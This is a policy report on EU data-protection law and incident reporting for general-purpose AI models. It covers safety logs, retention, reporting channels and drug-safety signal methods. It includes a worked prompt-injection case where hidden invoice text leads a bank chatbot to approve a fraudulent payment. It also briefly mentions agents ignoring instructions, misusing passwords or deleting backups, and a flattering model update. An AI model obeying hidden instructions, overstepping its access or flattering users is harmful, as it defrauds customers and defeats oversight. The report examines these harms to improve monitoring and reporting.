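The ePrivacy Directive prohibits others from intercepting, storing or monitoring electronic communications between people without the users' consent or specific legal authority. The rule covers ordinary phone calls and, since December 2020, internet messaging services.

This rule probably doesn't cover a conversation between one person and a chatbot, because the EU defines a messaging service as involving an exchange between people. But if an assistant built into a messaging or email service scanned everyone's messages for weapons queries, a legitimate interest under the GDPR would not be enough. The EU had to pass a temporary exception in 2021 to let messaging companies keep scanning voluntarily for child sexual abuse material.

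The directive also protects information stored on a user's device. A coding assistant may read files on the device to do what the user asked, but it would normally need consent to search other files for signs of misuse, because that search is not strictly necessary for the service the user requested.

### Running a safety log

A legal basis permits monitoring only for the purpose the developer has defined. A developer that keeps a log to find dangerous use cannot assume it may also use the log to train its next chatbot or to advertise. Vague descriptions of the purpose are risky. Legal 500's *The Data Protection Commission’s 2026 AI Insight Report* (2026) describes a company that wanted to train AI on every public post since its platform began, arguing that this was part of its original purpose to "enable and improve" its services. The DPC recommended excluding posts from before 2014, because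 people could not reasonably have expected them to be used this way, and the company complied.

Users must also know about the monitoring before it starts. Some companies told the DPC that AI for detecting fraud or illegal activity has to stay secret because criminals would learn to evade it. The regulator answered that telling people later does not make up for failing to inform them beforehand, according to ITPro's *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*. A developer can meet both concerns by disclosing that it screens chats, which broad dangers it looks for, when employees may read a chat and how long it keeps the text. It does not have to publish the wording or score that triggers a flag.

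The developer will almost certainly need a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to people and how the company will reduce them. Cuatrecasas' *EDPB adopts guidelines on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025) lists platforms' voluntary investigations among the high-risk situations that call for one. For a safety log, the assessment should cover the harm from false alarms as well as from leaks, because far more innocent users than attackers will trigger a flag.

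#### What the Irish regulator expects

The DPC's September 2026 report covers its supervision of about 180 AI products and services from 2021 to 2025. It deals mainly with training, but it also shows that the regulator expects companies to monitor their products after launch. Since 2023, the DPC has asked companies that create and deploy large language models to report, using live data, on how the models perform, whether their safeguards work and how the public reacts. The companies must then revisit their earlier risk assessments in light of the results.

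This makes it hard to argue that data protection law forbids developers from studying real use. But the DPC's reports concern risks to people's privacy and rights, and a company could compile much of the information without storing every chat. Supervision also does not give a developer official approval. William Fry's *DPC AI Report Part 1* (2026) explains that the DPC does not confirm a company's legal basis, impact assessment or safeguards. Its recommendations are not binding, although it can use its formal powers if a company ignores a serious concern.

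In January 2025, the DPC also discovered through its own monitoring that people using the free version of a chatbot on their phones could not opt out of AI training, which potentially affected 7.7 million users. A deletion timer or zero-retention setting for safety logs could fail in the same way, so a developer should test whether its systems delete data as described in its notice.

### Short retention and the five-year record

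Under the GDPR, a company may keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose of processing it requires. But under Measure 9.4 of the Code, signatories should keep documentation of the relevant information they gather on serious incidents for at least five years.

The two rules mostly apply to different material. The Code's five-year retention rule covers information about serious incidents, and nearly all chats have nothing to do with one. A separate ten-year rule in the Code's Transparency chapter covers model documentation, as Freshfields explains, so it is no reason to keep chats either.

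Deleting chats conflicts with investigating incidents when an incident comes to light late. If a developer deletes chats after 30 days and learns of an attack on day 90, the conversation that helped the attacker is gone. The developer has not broken the five-year rule, because it cannot document what it no longer holds, but it will have less evidence for analysing the cause. The Code's reporting deadlines don't prevent this, because they start only when the developer learns of the incident. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists them as 2 to 15 days for the first report, depending on severity, and 60 days after the incident's resolution for the final report.

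The five-year retention period for incident files comes from a voluntary code, and Article 55 of the AI Act requires documentation without setting a period. A developer should therefore be able to justify each item it keeps in identifiable form. It will usually need the prompts, the answers and the sequence of events for the full five years. It may not need the names of the attacker or other people in the chat once it has filed the final report and no legal dispute is pending. Replacing the names with codes and storing the key separately would satisfy most of the requirements of both the code and data protection law.

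### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The Digital Omnibus is a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Its AI provisions became law in summer 2026, but its changes to the GDPR are still proposals. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks with the European Parliament will begin once the Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

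Two of the proposals would help developers with safety monitoring. A new Article 88bis would make it easier to rely on legitimate interests when processing personal data for AI. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports the privacy group noyb's view that companies would be presumed to have an overriding interest, whatever their purpose, though noyb is a committed opponent and the wording may change. The other proposal would create an exception for sensitive data in the development and operation of AI systems, and the Council has added safeguards to it. Screening a live chatbot could plausibly count as operation, which would ease the problem with health and political data. However, the Commission's original version required companies to remove sensitive data they found in an AI system or its training data, unless this took disproportionate effort. A similar rule for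 safety logs could require developers to remove sensitive data they need as evidence.

A change to the rules on pseudonymised data, where codes replace names, would probably help less. The Commission proposed a narrower definition of personal data, which the EDPB strongly opposed, according to Mondaq's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report*. The Council's text keeps the current definition, and Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that a new Article 25a would clarify when coded data is personal. Data might then be anonymous for an outside researcher who cannot identify anyone, but it would remain personal for the developer that holds the account records.

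The changes backed by the EU Council would apparently leave the confidentiality of messages as it is. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* describes changes to the ePrivacy rules only for cookies and similar tracking.

### An example: scanning every chat for weapons queries

Suppose the developer with 100 million chats a month wants to find people seeking help with biological or chemical weapons. Each of its chats is between one person and the model. It considers three ways of keeping the data.

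| | Full text of every chat for a year | All chats for 30 days, confirmed cases for longer | Aggregate analysis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats in storage | About 1.2 billion | About 100 million, plus confirmed cases | None after the analysis |
| Can identify an attacker | Yes, including from old chats | Yes, if a flag or report arrives in time | No |
| Can show trends in use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
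| Can help explain an incident found after 90 days | Yes | Only if the software had flagged the chat | Hardly |
| Main legal weakness | Necessity and length of storage | Sensitive data, and errors in flagging | Sensitive data during the analysis |

Full storage can help detect misuse that someone spreads over four months of harmless-looking questions, since only the complete history would show what they were working towards. But it also creates an archive of over a billion conversations, nearly all of them innocent, which an intruder could steal or the company could later use for something else. If the AI Act required such an archive, the Act itself might be open to legal challenge, because the Court of Justice has already struck down EU law on data retention. Full storage might be defensible for a brief period after a risky new feature appears, or for particular accounts under investigation,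 but it would be hard to defend as a permanent policy for everyone.

Aggregate analysis is the easiest method to defend under data protection law, and it could show that questions about toxins had doubled since a new release. It would not show who was asking or whether the model had given them serious help, so it cannot be the only method for monitoring a risk where one user could cause mass deaths.

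Short retention with exceptions is the best of these choices, provided the developer deletes chats it flagged by mistake. In the earlier calculation, two rounds of automated checks left about 1,086 flagged chats a month, of which about 86 were harmful. If the developer kept every flagged chat for five years, it would have about 65,000, including about 60,000 from people who had done nothing wrong, such as chemistry students and novelists. If reviewers promptly identified the false alarms and the developer deleted them, it would keep about 5,000.

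A developer could partly make up for the 30-day limit by keeping a low-detail risk score for each account for several months. The score would still be personal data, and the developer would have to tell users about it. But the developer could use it to detect a slow build-up of suspicious questions without storing everything else those users had asked.

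## Reports from users and from businesses that build on the model

A developer's logs don't show what happens after a conversation ends. If a user then takes a dangerous dose of a drug, or an AI agent deletes a company's files, the developer will often find out only if somebody reports it. Three of the eleven methods in Measure 3.5 rely on such reports: end-user feedback, reporting channels and incident reporting forms.

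### Four kinds of report

Suppose a chatbot encourages a man with bipolar disorder to stop taking his medication. The developer could hear about it in four ways:

- The man gives the answer a thumbs-down because he found it long-winded. This is product feedback.
- He sends the developer the answer and complains that the model should never give such advice. This is a report of a harmful output, even if he ignored the advice.
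- His sister writes that he stopped taking the medication and is now in hospital. This is a report of harm suffered.
- An employee of the company that runs the chatbot writes, without giving a name, that managers have known about similar cases for months. This is an anonymous tip.

| Kind of report | Closest listed method | What it can show | What it often lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product feedback | End-user feedback | Which answers people dislike | The reason, and any effect outside the chat |
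| Harmful output | Reporting channels | What the model says or does | Whether anyone acted on it |
| Harm suffered | Incident reporting forms | The model's effects on people | The prompt and the model version |
| Anonymous tip | Anonymous reporting channels | Facts that people are afraid to report openly | A way to ask further questions |

The Code puts the words "anonymous" and "serious" in brackets, so a signatory may offer only reporting channels that require a name, and its incident forms may cover minor incidents too. A form for all incidents is probably more useful, because someone reporting a hospital stay may not know whether it is serious enough to count, and a form for serious incidents alone would exclude near misses.

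Ratings are plentiful but can mislead. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI identified a training signal based partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of the causes. Written complaints exposed the problem. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes how users posted that ChatGPT was endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication, and how OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later.

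A useful report covers the model version, the prompt, the output, the context, the harm and a way to contact the reporter. The version, prompt and output let the developer try to reproduce the behaviour. The context includes the product, any connected tools and the earlier conversation. A log cannot show the harm. Under Measure 9.2, a signatory's report on a serious incident must cover its dates, the victim and the chain of events, as far as the signatory knows them, and often only the people affected can provide this information.

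Few users know which model version they were using, so the product should ideally attach it automatically.

### The channels that signatories offer

According to OpenAI's help pages, a user reports an answer in ChatGPT by tapping the thumbs-down, then "Select an issue", then "Safety or Legal concern". Product feedback and safety reports therefore start with the same button, and a user who stops after the first tap has given only a rating.

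Users can also report shared conversations, advertisements and GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT. They do not need to sign in to report a shared conversation, according to OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?*. A separate web form, OpenAI's *Report Content*, has fields for links to the content, further information and whether the reporter believes the content is illegal.

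Mistral has a form for reporting content that is illegal, harmful or against its rules. Mistral AI's *How can I report harmful or illegal content?* explains that anyone who reports content gives the company the right to access the prompt and the answer to improve its services. This gives Mistral two of the fields it needs, but it could deter someone from reporting a conversation about their health. Screenshots collected by Frik and colleagues show that Anthropic's Claude and Google's AI Overviews also had feedback forms in March 2025.

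Businesses that use an API have no feedback button under each answer. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Just trying to help report errors*, a new API customer described a wrongly refused image request. The error message directed him to a help page, where he found no form for reporting the error. Another user advised him to use the support chat. This is one anecdote, but a customer with a more serious problem could have the same difficulty.

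Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 systems for reporting problems with AI, including four forms for signatories' models:

| Form | Accepts | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google's AI vulnerability programme | Vulnerabilities | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| OpenAI's content form | Safety incidents | 6–9 | 12–15 | No |
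| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities | 4 | 7 | No |

Of these four, the sister could properly use only OpenAI's content form. The other three are for reporting weaknesses in the software or the model, sometimes for a reward. Only 3 of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports. A form that works without a login may still require a name or an email address.

#### Channels designed for illegal content

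OpenAI explained in its report for 2024 that it accepts reports partly because the Digital Services Act requires it to. The Commission has since classed ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under that law, which brings stricter duties on illegal content, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026).

According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, its reviewers check reported content against the law and the company's terms, and close the report if they find no violation. That is reasonable for content moderation, the purpose of these channels, but a report may matter for systemic risk even if nobody has broken a rule. For example, an engineer might report that the model, using a new tool, broke into a test network she was authorised to attack. A content reviewer would find no violation, but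 the team assessing cyber risk would want to know at once.

#### Reporting to the AI Office

The Commission opened a whistleblower tool in November 2025 for people who have a professional connection to a model developer and suspect a breach of the AI Act. Recommendations on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the Act, include letting whistleblowers communicate anonymously and setting response times like those of national channels.

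The sister would not usually count as a whistleblower, but she could complain to a national market surveillance authority under Article 85 of the Act. Article 89 gives downstream providers, which build AI systems on another company's model, a right to complain about the model's developer. Both articles concern breaches of the Act, and a downstream provider must explain which provisions it believes the developer has broken. Someone who has only seen a model do something alarming may not be able to do that.

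### Whether people find the channels and use them

Frik and colleagues examined feedback tools in 32 products with generative AI features, including chatbots, search engines and online shops. All 32 prompted users for feedback, but the tools were often hard to find, were worded confusingly, or gave users no clear reason to use them. The study was a collaboration with eBay, whose staff rated 12 of the products for usability. Only 10 of the 32 products were dedicated AI tools. The study is good evidence of poor design, but it does not show how many people wanted to report something and gave up.

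Longpre and colleagues found that many researchers who look for flaws in AI did not know about existing reporting channels, particularly those of OpenAI and Anthropic, or which channel applied to a given flaw. Developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report.

People may also stop reporting if they hear nothing back. In September 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and reported 20 ChatGPT answers about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. OpenAI replied to one report within two weeks and did not say which, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. The test was small and used one account. OpenAI may have acted on reports without replying, but a real teenager would have had no way of knowing.

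The published figures reveal little about reports of systemic risk. OpenAI publishes data files on the notices it receives in the EU, sorted by alleged violation. The accompanying letter lists the services covered, which include ChatGPT and the Sora video generator but not the API. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 child-safety reports that the company sent to a US clearing house in the first half of 2026, but gives no total for reports received from users. Neither the page nor the letter gives the number of reports that led OpenAI to revisit a risk assessment, which would be the most useful figure for judging its channels under Measure 3.5.

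### Standard forms for reporting flaws

Someone who finds a flaw that affects several companies' models may have to fill out a different form for each company. Longpre and co-authors addressed this problem in a 2025 paper on flaw disclosure, which included a sample reporting process. They later turned the idea into an open-source tool, FLARE-AI.

The tool begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which questions follow. Six fields are compulsory, and a full report can have up to 30. If the flaw involves such abuse material, the tool directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because possessing the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise, it produces a report in a standard format that software can read. The reporter can download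 the report or send it to several developers, security agencies and incident databases at once.

To design the tool, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Reporters wanted short forms, while the companies and agencies that receive reports wanted more detail, so the choice of compulsory fields is a compromise between the number of reports and their quality. Developers need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and where the user was, yet most reporting systems have a standard field only for the model's name. Claude, for example, is available in many versions through Anthropic's website, its API and other companies' products.

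Early evidence suggests that a structured form can help ordinary users too. In *WeAudit* (2025), 45 participants filed 164 reports on the output of generative AI, and 31 of the participants said the structure helped them express their thoughts and understand the harm. Other people who checked the reports could understand the reporter's objection about 80% of the time. But the participants had agreed to take part in a study, so the result does not show that users would complete such a form unprompted. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI increases reporting or speeds up responses.

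FLARE-AI is not designed for reporting to regulators and does not format reports for the AI Office. A signatory could still use FLARE-AI's fields and add whatever else Measure 9.2 requires.

A standard format also makes it easier to analyse reports together. One hospital admission after a chatbot conversation could have many causes, but 50 similar cases soon after the same update would be a strong warning. Dai and colleagues argue that many reporting systems miss such patterns because they resolve each complaint separately. Their example is the US consumer finance regulator, which forwards complaints to banks and requires them to respond. Academics who analysed the complaints together found worrying trends, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from the complaints database.

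### Why users seldom report the most serious misuse

Users are well placed to report offensive or wrong answers because they see them. But for most of the risks the Code specifies, the user has no reason to report the conversation, and the victim never sees it.

With biological or chemical weapons, the only person in the conversation may be the one planning the attack. With cyber offence, the victim sees a convincing email or a damaged network, which may not show that a model was involved. People persuaded by a manipulation campaign may not think they were manipulated, and may have read the material on social media without knowing that a model wrote it.

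Someone supervising an AI agent may be the first to notice signs of loss of control, such as the agent ignoring an instruction or using a password it was not supposed to use. But they may regard this as an ordinary fault and report it only with a thumbs-down. A developer that wants to learn about such cases should therefore have its risk team search product feedback as well as safety reports.

Sometimes someone other than the user knows about the misuse. A colleague might see a suspicious conversation in a shared account, or a relative might find one on a family computer. Anonymous channels are most valuable for these reports, because the person reporting may be afraid of the user or unwilling to accuse them openly.

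A developer that has received no reports about weapons has learned almost nothing about whether anyone is using its model to develop them. In its Model Report, it should not present the lack of reports as evidence that the risk is low.

### What downstream providers know

A downstream provider may know things the model's developer can't see. A bank knows which customers lost money, and a hospital knows which patient received the wrong treatment. Dai and colleagues describe a hospital system that analyses clinicians' reports about an AI tool for writing medical notes. The system can look for patterns, such as errors with medicines taken on a schedule, and pass them to the tool's maker. If the maker built the tool on someone else's model, that model's developer would hear of the patterns only if the maker passed them on.

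Measure 9.1 does little to ensure that downstream providers report to Signatories. Signatories tell them about reporting channels, if there are any, but downstream providers have usually not signed the Code and have made no commitment to report. Under Measure 10.1, a Signatory must also describe how its model is integrated into AI systems, but only "insofar as the Signatory is aware".

An information-sharing agreement of the kind the Code's recitals anticipate can fill some of the gap. A developer could require its business customers to report serious incidents and near misses within a fixed time, name a contact for this, and agree in advance which prompts and answers they may disclose. Without such terms, a customer may decide that its confidentiality duties prevent it from sending anything useful. The developer will often be unable to tell when a customer has failed to report, even if the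 agreement requires it.

Businesses also have commercial reasons not to report incidents to the developer. A written report could become evidence in a lawsuit, and news of the incident could damage the business's reputation. If the misuse came from a customer's account, the business may fear that the developer will suspend its access to the model. It may also be reluctant to share information with a developer that sells a competing product. Adding a filter or switching to another model is often quicker than explaining the problem to the developer. Signatories recognise in the Code that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this does not protect a business from lawsuits by its own customers.

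#### Incident duties in the AI Act

Legal duties to report incidents do not solve this problem. Once it applies, Article 73 of the AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems, such as systems that assess whether people qualify for a loan, to report serious incidents to national authorities. *Logging and incident management*, guidance from Norway's health directorate (Helsedirektoratet), says that users of high-risk systems are also expected to help monitor them.

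A chatbot that answers general questions about bank accounts would not normally be high-risk, so Article 73 would not cover it. Even for a high-risk system, the article does not require a report to the developer of the underlying model. A bank may also have to report a major IT incident to its financial supervisor under a separate EU law, but that report does not go to the model's developer either.

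A signatory that sells only API access can use business customers' reports in place of end-user feedback only if those customers send reports.

### A complaint about a bank's chatbot

Suppose a software firm builds a chatbot for a bank on a signatory's model. A customer uploads an invoice and asks whether it is genuine. The invoice contains hidden text instructing the chatbot to approve it. The chatbot replies that the invoice looks fine, and the customer pays €4,000 to a fraudster. The developer would want to know about this, because other systems built on the model may follow hidden instructions too. Her complaint could be lost at any of eight points:

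1. The customer discovers the fraud three weeks later. She blames the fraudster and does not mention the chatbot.
2. The bank's complaints team records a payment fraud, decides whether to refund her and closes the case.
3. Someone at the bank looks for the conversation, but the bank has deleted it or has not kept the uploaded invoice.
4. The software firm finds the hidden text, adds a filter to the bank's chatbot and considers the problem solved.
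5. The bank's lawyers remove so much confidential information from the report that the developer could not reproduce the fault.
6. The software firm cannot find a suitable channel. A form for harmful content does not fit, and a security programme may not accept this kind of attack. Longpre and colleagues note that Google defines four categories of prompt attack but accepts only three in its vulnerability programme.
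7. The developer's reviewer sees a polite sentence about an invoice, which breaks no content rule, and closes the report.
8. The developer's security team fixes the fault but does not tell the people who assess systemic risk.

If three-quarters of such complaints got past each point, only about one in ten would reach the risk assessment.

The signatory directly controls the last three points. It can provide a form for business customers, train reviewers to recognise faults that break no content rule, and require the security team to pass on what it learns. It can also make earlier losses less likely by giving every answer a reference number that the software firm stores with the customer's chat. The firm could then report a fault by sending the number and a sentence about the harm. The signatory could use the number to identify the model version and, if it still had the log, find the hidden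 text. But if the signatory deletes ordinary chats after 30 days and the bank takes two weeks to investigate, the report will arrive about five days after the chat is deleted.

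## What drug safety reporting shows about the value of voluntary reports

Medicines regulators have worked for decades with reports that are incomplete, unverified and mostly voluntary. Doctors, pharmacists and patients describe suspected side effects, and regulators look for patterns that no single reporter could see, which they call pharmacovigilance. A model developer could use the same methods to decide when a group of complaints deserves investigation, but experience with medicines also shows how much such reports miss.

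### From a side effect to a warning

Suppose a woman faints two days after starting a new blood-pressure medicine. She or her doctor can report this to the national medicines authority or the manufacturer, and neither has to be sure the medicine caused the fainting. A valid report needs only an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected medicine and a suspected reaction. Good reports also include the dose, the dates, the patient's other medicines and the outcome.

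Her report is voluntary, but a manufacturer that receives it must send it to EudraVigilance, the EU-wide database run by the European Medicines Agency (EMA). The deadline is generally 15 days if the reaction is serious and 90 days if it is not. According to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026), the database held 31.2 million reports on 17.9 million cases at the end of 2025. Each case concerns one patient and may include follow-up reports.

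A "signal" is information suggesting that a medicine may cause a reaction and that someone should investigate. EMA divides the handling of signals into steps, which work roughly as follows:

1. Detection: software counts the reports for each medicine and reaction, and specialists review the unusual combinations.
2. Validation: EMA or a national authority checks whether there is enough evidence of a possible new risk, or of a change in a known one.
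3. Confirmation: the country or expert responsible for the medicine decides whether the signal should go further.
4. Assessment: EMA's safety committee decides how urgent the signal is and weighs the evidence.
5. Recommendation: the committee may propose a new warning in the leaflet, a letter to doctors, a formal review or simply continued monitoring.

Few potential signals lead to a recommendation to change a medicine's product information. EMA's staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail in 2025. The safety committee assessed 60 confirmed signals that year, 33 validated by EMA and 27 by national authorities, and 26 of the 60 led to such a recommendation.

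One of the 2025 signals concerned older people who needed hospital treatment after receiving a live vaccine against chikungunya, a viral disease spread by mosquitoes. EMA reports that analysis of EudraVigilance was central to the assessment, and that the European Commission then triggered a formal review. The reports justified a quick precaution during the review, when EMA temporarily advised against vaccinating people aged 65 and over. In July 2025, once it had better evidence, EMA lifted that restriction but recommended the vaccine only for people at significant risk of infection.

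### The proportional reporting ratio

A common way for software to pick out an unusual combination of product and problem is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR). It compares the share of one product's reports that concern a given problem with the same share for all other products. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) developed the method on reports from the UK's Yellow Card scheme in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*.

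A developer could apply it to a new version of its model. Suppose the developer has received 1,000 reports about that version, 30 of them about self-harm, and 50,000 reports about all other versions, 200 of them about self-harm.

| | Reports about self-harm | Reports about anything else |
|---|---|---|
| New version | a = 30 | b = 970 |
| All other versions | c = 200 | d = 49,800 |

The formula is:

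PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)]

Self-harm accounts for 3% of the reports on the new version (30 of 1,000), a share 7.5 times as large as the 0.4% for the other versions (200 of 50,000).

Evans and his co-authors looked for at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from what chance alone would likely produce. A study that EMA ran to test its methods also required three reports, along with a 95% confidence interval for the PRR entirely above 1. The example passes both tests easily, with a chi-squared value above 140 and an interval from about 5 to 11.

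The extra conditions matter when there are few reports. If only three of the new version's 300 reports were about self-harm, the PRR would be 2.5, which looks worrying. But the result would fail both tests, because chi-squared would be about 2.7 and the interval would start at about 0.8. A developer could also require a higher ratio to reduce false alarms, but would then miss more real problems.

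### Why a high ratio is not proof of cause

A ratio of 7.5 is a good reason to read the 30 reports but doesn't show that the new version caused any self-harm. When Evans and colleagues applied their criteria to 15 newly marketed drugs, they found 481 signals. About 70% were known side effects, 13% probably came from the patients' underlying illness, and the other 17% needed further evaluation.

Similarly, EMA (2022) warns that an illness or another medicine may have caused a reported reaction. The equivalent for a model is a change in who uses it. If a company that runs a companionship app switches to the new version, more people who are already lonely or depressed will use it. Self-harm reports could then rise even if the new version handles such conversations better than the old one.

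Publicity can have the same effect. Suppose the new version is no worse than the others, so that only four of its first 1,000 reports concern self-harm. A newspaper story about the version then prompts 26 more people to report earlier experiences involving self-harm. The version now has 30 self-harm reports out of 1,026, and its PRR rises from 1 to 7.3. The 26 experiences may all be real, but no story prompted people with similar experiences of older versions to report them. The developer should therefore record when each event happened as well as when the report arrived.

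Unrelated complaints can also lower the ratio and hide a problem. Suppose 9,000 people complain that the new version is slow. The same 30 self-harm reports are now 0.3% of 10,000 reports, and the PRR falls to 0.75, although the self-harm cases have not changed. To avoid this, a developer could recalculate the ratio without complaints about speed and price.

Some problems get little publicity. Dai and colleagues compare the flattering ChatGPT update, which was easy to illustrate in a funny or alarming post, with accounts on Reddit of severe mental health crises involving "spiritual delusions". They knew of no public response by OpenAI to the delusions comparable to its withdrawal of the update, but they acknowledge that the delusions were probably harder to fix. Still, with a formal count of reports, a developer would depend less on which problems happen to spread online.

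### How many events go unreported

Hazell and Shakir's 2006 review covered 37 studies from 12 countries. *Why are there deadly drugs?* gives its median under-reporting rate as 94%, which means people reported only about 6 in every 100 side effects. If the same were true of the self-harm reports, 30 reports could represent 30/0.06 = 500 events.

However, reporting rates vary widely, even for severe reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, in which the national programme had received reports of only 4% of 674 cases. Australian studies of hospital patients found much higher reporting rates.

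| Evidence on reporting | Share reported | Events that 30 reports would imply |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic epidermal necrolysis, Canada | 4% | 750 |
| Median of Hazell and Shakir's studies | 6% | 500 |
| Severe allergic reactions, Australia | 47.5% | About 63 |
| Severe skin reactions at one Australian centre | 71.6% | About 42 |

So 500 is an illustration, and a developer should not put it in a Model Report as an estimate. Nobody has shown that chatbot users report harm at the same rate as doctors report side effects. The rate for chatbot users could be far lower, since many don't know that a reporting channel exists.

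A developer could estimate what share of harms its users report. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) compared the reactions that people had reported, relative to the doses sold, with those that researchers found by actively following patients. Similarly, a developer could survey a random sample of its users. If 1 in 2,000 described a certain kind of harm, but only 1 in 40,000 users had reported one, the reporting rate would be about 5%. This would work for fairly common harms such as bad medical advice, but not for something that happens to one user in ten million.

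Under-reporting is less of a problem for the PRR. If people report 6% of self-harm cases for every version, the low rate affects both sides of the comparison and largely cancels out. Under-reporting distorts the PRR when the reporting rate differs between versions. If users of the new version were twice as likely to report self-harm, perhaps because the app had just added a clearer form, about half of the PRR of 7.5 would come from the form.

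#### The missing number of users

Neither the PRR nor the estimate of 500 events shows how likely the harm is. The same 500 events would mean a rate of 1 in 200 among 100,000 users, but 1 in 200,000 among 100 million. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) lists the lack of such base rates as an unresolved problem in AI incident reporting.

A developer that hosts its own model is better placed than a drug regulator here, because it knows how many accounts used each version and how often. Outsiders usually don't have these figures, and the developer of an open-weight model may not have them either.

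Knowing the number of users is still not enough to interpret reports of self-harm, because some people would have harmed themselves without the chatbot. Analysts of VAERS, the American vaccine reporting system, handle this problem by comparing the number of reports with the number of such events expected without vaccination. The comparison can be more useful within particular groups. Dai and colleagues describe how doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Researchers later used VAERS reports to establish that the increased risk was concentrated in younger men. A harm confined to teenagers could be just as hard to see in a chatbot's overall figures, and a developer would need to know users' ages to look for it.

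### How well the comparison fits AI models

#### Changing versions

A medicine usually keeps the same active ingredient for years, so reports about it accumulate. An AI developer may replace a model within months and change its instructions or safety filters before then. If reports don't identify the version, the developer can't fill in the four cells of the PRR table correctly.

Drug safety reporting also moves more slowly than an AI developer would need to. EudraVigilance produces its statistical reports on a substance every month, three months or six months. *A description of signals during the first 18 months* reports that the safety committee, in its early days, took a median of 30 days and a mean of 75 to reach a decision on a signal. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update after about a week. A developer would therefore need to check its reports daily or weekly after a release, when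 it has the fewest reports.

Frequent changes can, however, help identify causes. If self-harm reports rise after an update and fall when the developer reverses it, this is better evidence of cause than the ratio alone. Doctors use similar reasoning when a symptom disappears after a patient stops taking a medicine.

#### Reports from the public

Health professionals can often distinguish a side effect from a symptom of the illness, and everyone who submits a case codes it with the same medical dictionary. Chatbot users have no such training or shared vocabulary. One user may write that the model "was toxic" and another that it encouraged her to stop eating, though both may mean the same thing.

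But the medical system also uses reports from the public. In 2025, patients and consumers in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) directly submitted 113,300 reports, about 18% of all reports from the area. EMA's own figure is about 6% because it divides the same reports by the worldwide total. Untrained reporters are therefore not a reason to reject the comparison, although someone has to sort their reports into consistent categories. A language model could do much of that sorting if people check a sample.

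#### Deliberate misuse

The comparison with drug safety reporting is weakest for misuse. Patients have little reason to hide a bad reaction, but people who misuse a model seldom report themselves. Correcting for under-reporting does not help a developer that has received no reports.

Pharmacovigilance is therefore a reasonable guide for accidental harms, such as damage to mental health or an AI agent deleting files it was told to keep, but a poor one for biological weapons and most cyberattacks. For those, a developer needs its own usage data and information from investigators.

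#### A shared database

In 2025, 1,174 companies sent reports to EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected side effects of medicines. AI companies mostly keep user reports to themselves, and public databases of AI incidents mainly collect events reported in the news. Keeping reports separate limits what even a careful developer can learn.

If ten developers each received two reports of an AI agent deleting a customer's backups after reading the same kind of instruction, none would reach the usual minimum of three reports. Together, their 20 reports would show an obvious pattern.

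A developer that compares only versions of its own model also can't detect a fault they all share. If every version encourages self-harm equally often, each will have a PRR of about 1, however high the rate. A comparison with other companies' models could reveal the problem, though it would be fair only if the companies collected and classified reports in similar ways. A company with a prominent safety button would receive more safety reports than one that hid its form on a help page.

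EudraVigilance also offers some evidence that central analysis is useful. Drug companies monitored the database for selected substances in a trial between February 2018 and December 2025, and sent regulators 61 separate notifications of signals. Regulators considered 13 valid and eventually confirmed one. In 2025 alone, 60 confirmed signals went to the safety committee, none of them from this route. Companies also report safety problems in other ways, so they may have found more than these figures suggest. The EU has since dropped the requirement to send these notifications.

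Sharing reports can create duplicates. After EudraVigilance's relaunch in 2017, companies downloaded reports, "improved" them and submitted them again without new information, according to Citeline's *Pharma's Well-Intentioned 'Improvements' To ICSRs Causing Problems In EudraVigilance*. Three copies of one report could meet the minimum for a signal. AI reports would also be duplicated whenever a user complained to both an app's maker and the model's developer.

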